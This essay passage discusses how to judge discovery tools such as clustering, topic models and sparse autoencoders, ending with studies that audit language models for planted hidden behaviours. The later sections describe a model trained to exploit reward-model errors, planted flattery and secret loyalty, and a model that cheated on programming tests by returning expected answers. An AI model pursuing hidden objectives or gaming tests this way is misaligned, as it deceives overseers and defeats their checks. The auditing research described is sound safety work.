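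If the ratings rise only after the sentence about volunteering, the claim about the model's behaviour no longer depends on the SAE. But only an intervention on the activations can test whether the model uses this particular feature. The two tests can disagree. Editing the activations may have no effect because another feature carries the same information. It may also have the opposite of the expected effect, as happened with FBXW7 in neurons, and a researcher who reports only the size of the change would miss the reversal.

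A hypothesis can also be tested against real-world outcomes. Sengupta and colleagues tested whether web forms are more successful if they are centred and have a soft shadow. They worked with a large company that showed the new design to a random half of its visitors. The new form brought in 15,100 sign-ups and the old one 3,400. Because the company assigned visitors at random, this is much stronger evidence that the design matters than any correlation between past designs and sign-ups.

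### The list behind a confirmation rate

The researchers chose one hypothesis to test in the form experiment, and it succeeded. This shows that the system can produce a useful hypothesis, but gives almost no idea of how often. The same is true of TSC1 in mice and of DNAJB6, the one chaperone that Resnick and colleagues followed up in detail. DNAJB6 protected motor neurons in a mouse model of ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves. Both candidates were chosen for good reasons, and those reasons make them a poor guide to the rest of the list.

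Confirmation rates based on more candidates have the same problem if the list is incomplete. Pegoraro and colleagues' rates of 80% and 23% come from one experiment and differ only in how far down the list you count. Sanchez and colleagues' five genes are 12% of the 43 they tried in neurons but 1% of their original 481, and we can't tell from either percentage how many of the other 438 would have worked. Readers can work out both percentages from the published counts.

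Expert ratings need the same care. In their abstract, Sengupta and colleagues report 25 reviewed hypotheses, 88% of them novel. According to the study description, the researchers sampled 10 hypotheses and five professors each reviewed five of them, so the 25 reviews covered at most 10 different hypotheses.

A feature search can lose candidates at more stages than a genetic screen, because people often discard features before any formal test. Suppose a researcher reads the descriptions of 200 top-ranked features, drops 180 as unclear or uninteresting, tests the remaining 20 on held-out texts and confirms 15. The 75% confirmation rate is a fair estimate of how often features chosen by this researcher pass the held-out test. Someone who plans to test all 200 automatically needs the rate for the whole set, which could be anywhere from 7.5% to 97.5%, depending on how many of the discarded features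 would have passed. Testing a random 20 of the 180 would narrow this range, as the 77 predicted negatives did for the yeast screen.

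## Judging a tool by what its users do with it

Even if most of a tool's hits hold up, the tool may have added nothing, because its users might have found the same things by reading a sample of the data. Some researchers therefore compare what people achieve with and without the tool, or follow its findings for years to see what they lead to.

### Clusters for a purpose

Von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012) argue in *Clustering* that whether one clustering is better than another depends on why the user wants groups. They think searching for the best general algorithm is hopeless and propose cataloguing clustering problems by use, so that researchers can develop a suitable test for each kind.

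Suppose 24 old houses stand along a road, one at every kilometre from 0 to 20 and one each at kilometres 23, 24 and 25. An archaeologist looking for separate settlements would divide them at the gap between kilometres 20 and 23. A delivery firm that wants two depots, each at the mean position of the houses it serves, would do better to divide them between kilometres 12 and 13, because the longest trip from a depot then falls from 10 km to about 6.5 km. The firm's division also scores better on the k-means criterion, with a sum of squared distances of 349 against 772 for the archaeologist's.

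In *What are the true clusters?*, Hennig (2015) thinks researchers can be rigorous without a single true clustering if they say openly what kind of cluster they need and choose a method to match. *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) gives examples of such requirements, such as small distances within groups, large distances between groups, an average member that represents its group well, or stable groups. These requirements can conflict, as they do with the houses.

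Hennig also distinguishes realist aims, where the researcher hopes to discover groups that exist in the world, from constructive aims, where the groups serve a practical purpose. A biologist who wants to identify species has a realist aim and has to explain how species differences would appear in the data. Species vary greatly in size and geographical range, so Hennig advises against k-means, which penalises large distances within a group. The company that split its smoothly varying customers in two made a mistake only if it had a realist aim, and the boundary was fine if it wanted to send a catalogue to the bigger spenders.

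Researchers can choose a clustering to suit their purpose, but Van Mechelen, Hennig and Kiers (2023) warn in *Onset of an outline map to get a hold on the jungle* that those who choose their analysis after seeing earlier results can become overconfident in the outcome. Developers can make a similar mistake with a whole tool if they pick its purpose after seeing where it fails. After other researchers reported poor results for SAEs on detection and steering, Peng and colleagues argued that SAEs are for discovering unknown concepts. Judging a tool by its purpose supports their argument, but it also means that SAEs have to do well in tests of discovery.

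### Scholars, senators and topics

Justin Grimmer and Gary King tested discovery directly in *General Purpose Computer-Assisted Clustering and Conceptualization* (2011). Their program runs many clustering methods on the same documents and places the results on a map, with similar clusterings close together. The user explores the map, and the program can produce a new clustering for any point on it by blending nearby ones.

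Two scholars judged clusterings of text collections they were already studying, one about immigration and the other about genetic testing. Each compared six clusterings, two from the new program and two from each of two standard methods, in all 15 possible pairs. Both times, one of the new program's clusterings beat all the others. This tests something close to what users want, but with only two judges. If all the clusterings had been equally good, both favourites would still have come from the new program about one time in nine.

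Grimmer and King also used the program themselves on 200 press releases from US senator Frank Lautenberg. Political scientists usually said that members of Congress use them to advertise themselves, claim credit and take positions. One cluster suggested another category, releases that taunt the other party. Grimmer and King then trained a classifier to detect taunting in about 64,000 releases from many senators and found it was common. The clustering only had to suggest the category, as in hypothesis generation with SAEs. But nobody had a political scientist read the 200 releases without using the program, so we can't tell whether a careful reader would have noticed the taunting anyway.

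Kevin Quinn and colleagues (2010) asked a different question in *How to Analyze Political Attention with Minimal Assumptions and Costs*. They fitted a topic model to more than 118,000 speeches in the US Senate from 1997 to 2004 and wanted to use the topics to measure what senators paid attention to. They checked five kinds of validity:

- **Semantic validity:** each topic has a coherent meaning, and related topics are related in a sensible way.
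- **Convergent construct validity:** the measure agrees with existing measures where it should.
- **Discriminant construct validity:** it departs from existing measures where it should.
- **Predictive validity:** it responds to outside events, so that speeches about war, for example, increase when the country goes to war.
- **Hypothesis validity:** researchers can use it to test claims about politics.

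Rating and intrusion tasks test only the first of these. The others need information from outside the model, such as a record of events. For example, checking whether the obituary topic's weight rises on pages of death notices could have shown that the topic was meaningful, even though raters couldn't find its intruder.

In *Topic Model or Topic Twaddle?*, Caitlin Doogan and Wray Buntine (2021) argued that standard evaluation tasks for topic models don't resemble what researchers do with topics, so they included a task in which people write their own topic labels. On some specialised collections, the usual coherence scores did not identify the most suitable model or number of topics.

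### Records that take decades

Some discoveries in genomics are old enough that we can trace what came of them. In 2000, Charles Perou, Therese Sørlie and colleagues clustered 65 samples of breast tissue, mostly tumours, by the activity of their genes. They found groups later named luminal, HER2-enriched, basal-like and normal-like. Later studies linked the groups to survival, and in 2009 Joel Parker and colleagues published a 50-gene test for assigning tumours to them. The US regulator cleared a commercial test based on those genes in 2013. Doctors now routinely sort breast cancers into similar groups, although they usually use cheaper tests of a few proteins.

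This is a success for clustering, but it's hard to say how much credit the clustering deserves. Before 2000, doctors already tested tumours for HER2 and for the oestrogen receptor, which most luminal tumours have, and they had drugs aimed at both. The link with survival is also weaker evidence than it looks, since most large random sets of genes predict survival in breast cancer. Part of the original result has not held up. The normal-like group may largely reflect healthy tissue mixed into the samples, and in 2010 Britta Weigelt and colleagues compared several published ways of assigning single tumours to subtypes and found that only the basal-like group was consistent across them.

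The breast cancer subtypes are also a hand-picked success, and many other clusterings of tumours produced nothing useful. Eric Minikel and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Refining the Impact of Genetic Evidence on Clinical Success* by counting failures too. They checked whether human genetic studies linked the drug target to the disease in many thousands of target-disease pairs. Programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to go from the first clinical trials to approval. If, for example, 10% of programmes without genetic support succeeded, about 26% of those with it would.

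Companies chose which of these programmes to run, so the comparison is observational. Biologists often understand genes with strong genetic evidence better for other reasons, and that knowledge may have helped the drugs succeed. An approved drug can also encourage research on its target, which makes a genetic link more likely to turn up. Drugs commonly take about a decade to get through clinical trials, so the record mostly reflects decisions made long ago.

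SAEs are too new to have a comparable record, and researchers change the designs so often that in ten years they would be judging SAEs nobody uses any more. To test whether SAEs are useful, researchers therefore have to set up a situation in which someone needs to discover something, and check whether an SAE helps.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) judged tools by what their users did with them in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They taught a language model about errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also began to exploit errors it had learned about but never practised exploiting. Four teams who did not know about this training then investigated the model for concerning behaviour and its causes.

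Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Between them, they used SAEs, prompts designed to make the model reveal itself, and searches of its training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and didn't find it. SAEs let the teams see which concepts were active inside the model and follow up the suspicious ones. But the successful teams could also search the training data, which included documents about reward-model errors, so they might have succeeded without SAEs.

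The test shows that skilled people with good access can find a planted objective, but it gives little evidence about what SAEs added. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail for some other reason, the team with the least access would still have been the one to fail a quarter of the time. If SAEs raised a team's chance of success from 50% to 75%, a large effect, researchers would need about 55 teams with SAEs and 55 without to detect it with 80% power at the 5% significance level. No one can run that many, and a team can't investigate the same model again after it learns the answer.

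### Agents in place of teams

In 2026, several groups replaced the human teams with language-model agents, which can repeat an investigation as often as researchers like. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) planted behaviours such as flattery and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed et al., 2026) planted decision rules, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) planted quirks such as a fixation on submarines. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) used behaviours that nobody had planted.

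| Study | What the agent had to work out | What helped most | Help from SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Which of 14 behaviours each of 56 models had | Many varied prompts written by a second language model | Little |
| Zhong and colleagues | The decision rule in each of 720 models | Gradients, if the model gave no honest explanation | No reliable benefit |
| Szablewski and colleagues | The quirk in each of 61 models | Varied with how the researchers had planted the quirk | Little valid signal |
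| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether a change to a prompt would change the model's behaviour | Reading the conversation | None |

In Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark, an agent could chat with a model, in some runs with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with a tool in which a second language model wrote many text openings for the model being investigated to continue. Each figure comes from 896 runs, 16 on each of 56 models, so the number of trials is no longer the main limitation, although the benchmark has only 14 behaviours.

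SAEs made a clear difference for one model, whose hidden behaviour was scepticism about laws to regulate AI. The agent found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs with an SAE and 1 of 16 without. If SAEs made no difference, a gap that large would have less than a 1% chance of occurring for any one model, but the chance of seeing at least one such gap across 56 models could be as high as one in three. The agent did see features about AI governance and regulation, which makes luck a less likely explanation. But this was one of the 12 models the researchers had used to develop their tools, so the result may overstate how well the tools work. On the same model, two of the prompting tools each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

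Failures are also hard to interpret, because use-based tests measure the tool and its user together, and a user can ignore a good clue. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The agent investigating it saw relevant features, about the input and output formats of programming contests, but then asked generic questions about coding. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a better investigator might have used the same features successfully.

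### Users who would have succeeded anyway

A skilled user may also not need the tool. Zhong and colleagues point out that if someone can learn a model's hidden rule by asking it the right questions, an apparent gain from an internal tool may come only from better questioning. They call this the elicitation confounder and control for it by varying how honest their models are.

Each model made yes-or-no decisions based on one to four of ten facts, such as a car's price or colour. Some models were trained to explain the true rule, some to give no explanation and some to state a false rule confidently. An agent saw ten decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions. When the models explained their rules honestly, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. For the other models, gradient-based methods raised the agent's accuracy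 by 3–5 percentage points. SAEs did not reliably help.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can add:

$$
0\le \mathrm{Acc}^{*}(D,V,W)-\mathrm{Acc}^{*}(D,V)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\, I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}
$$

Here $D$ is the set of observed decisions, $V$ is the model's own explanation, $W$ is the tool's output, and $\mathrm{Acc}^{*}$ is the best accuracy anyone could achieve from the listed evidence. The term $I$ is the information that $W$ gives about the model's decision $Y$ on a new input $X$, beyond what the user already knows. If $I$ is 0.02 nats (a unit of information), the tool can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. The limit is zero if the tool only repeats an honest explanation the model has already given.

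The poor result for SAEs has at least two possible explanations. Zhong and colleagues found that most tools other than gradients mainly reflected which facts were in the input, not which ones the decision depended on. The SAEs also came from GemmaScope, a published collection that Google trained on the original Gemma 2 models, so they may have had no features for the rules the researchers planted later. Any ready-made SAE could have the same problem when researchers use it on a model that has been trained further.

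### How the researchers hid the behaviour

Planting a behaviour in a model gives an experiment a known answer, but the planting method can make that answer unrealistically easy to find. Szablewski and colleagues tested this by planting the same quirk in several ways. Some models learned it from example conversations, some from invented documents and some from preference data, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. In one version, the researchers worked the quirk into a model's original preference data, so the model learned it along with everything else at that stage.

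The researchers adjusted the training so that all versions showed the quirk about equally often, usually within six percentage points. The versions still differed greatly in how easily the internal tools revealed the quirk, and no way of planting it was consistently the easiest or hardest to detect. But the more realistic version was often harder than the usual ones, and models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model were generally much harder still. The researchers excluded SAEs from their main comparison because they got so little out of them, so the results mostly show how hard the quirk was to detect with other tools. The models also had only about a billion parameters.

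*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar problem in medical models. An agent used SAE features and other tools to audit 163 models with planted biases in clinical reasoning. The Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words, revealed less about gender bias in models that had kept more of their original skill at ordinary conversation (correlation −0.40). It revealed more about race bias in models that were more accurate on medical tasks (correlation 0.49). A comparison of tools can therefore depend on how well the models were built.

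Karvonen and colleagues ran models on real user conversations, without planting anything, and had a language model flag unexpected behaviours. An agent then edited the prompts to find out what caused each one. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short function that produces random numbers. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers when the function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed them "a" and "b".

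Such experiments provide answers without anyone having to know the cause beforehand. Karvonen and colleagues gave another agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some agents could also look up the features active on chosen words. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the frequency moved by at most 15. None of the three internal tools, including SAEs, improved the predictions on either of the two main models. Using two other language models as the agent did not help, and neither did an overnight search for better instructions. The tools changed some predictions, but they misled the agent about as much as they helped it.

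This is the strongest negative result of the four, since the behaviours were natural and the experimenters tried hard to make the tools work. But the agent already had a proposed cause and effect to judge, which in Peng and colleagues' terms is a task with known concepts, where they expect SAEs to do worst. To test discovery, researchers would have to let the agent propose the edits itself, with and without an SAE, and could then count how many worked.

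### Finding differences between collections of text

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a test of discovery. The researchers feed each document to one language model and record each SAE feature's highest activation in the text. This gives 65,536 numbers per document, one for each feature, and most features have a machine-written description. To compare two collections, they look for the features whose frequency differs most. The dictionary appears to be the same one that helped so little in Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark, but here it is used to label text rather than to expose something a model has learned to hide.

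Jiang and colleagues compared the SAE method with two methods that ask a language model to list the differences directly. For the answers of different chat models, SAEs suggested larger differences on average, according to a language model that checked every answer. One such difference was that xAI's Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions about 20 percentage points more often than any of the nine other models. The two methods without SAEs used 2–8 times as many tokens to generate hypotheses, partly because they have to reread every answer for each new comparison.

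The researchers built the competing methods themselves, and a larger difference is not necessarily a more important one. SAEs tended to suggest specific habits, such as asking clarifying questions, while the language models suggested broader ones, such as flawed reasoning, which may matter more to a user. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Elias Kempf and colleagues, 2026) later found that a simple method based on language models could compete with SAEs at this task.

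SAEs also let users choose what kind of groups they want, as Hennig recommends. Jiang and colleagues clustered 1,000 worked solutions to school maths problems. Ordinary embeddings grouped them by subject, such as money or time, and so did embeddings designed to follow instructions, even with an instruction to focus on reasoning style. Clustering on just the SAE features related to step-by-step reasoning grouped the solutions by how they were written. Solutions in one group used words like "first" and "then", and those in another used "so" and "since". These groups were looser than some of the subject groups. Using only descriptions of the groups, a language model put 55–75% of the solutions in the right group, compared with 42–98% for ordinary embeddings.

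The most convincing example is a finding about a real model. Jiang and colleagues searched 10,000 examples from the data used to train Tulu 3, an open language model, for features in prompts that often occurred with particular features in answers. Prompts with maths and lists went with answers containing the word "hope", because of the stock phrase "I hope it is correct". A language model given the same data did not find this connection. The researchers then wrote new prompts and found that Tulu 3 had learned to use the phrase, while a related model without this training never used it. The phrase came from a formatting instruction that Tulu 3's developers had given to the model that wrote the examples. Someone who knew about that instruction might have expected the phrase in answers to maths problems, but probably not in answers to coding questions, where it also appeared if the question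 had several parts and a named character.
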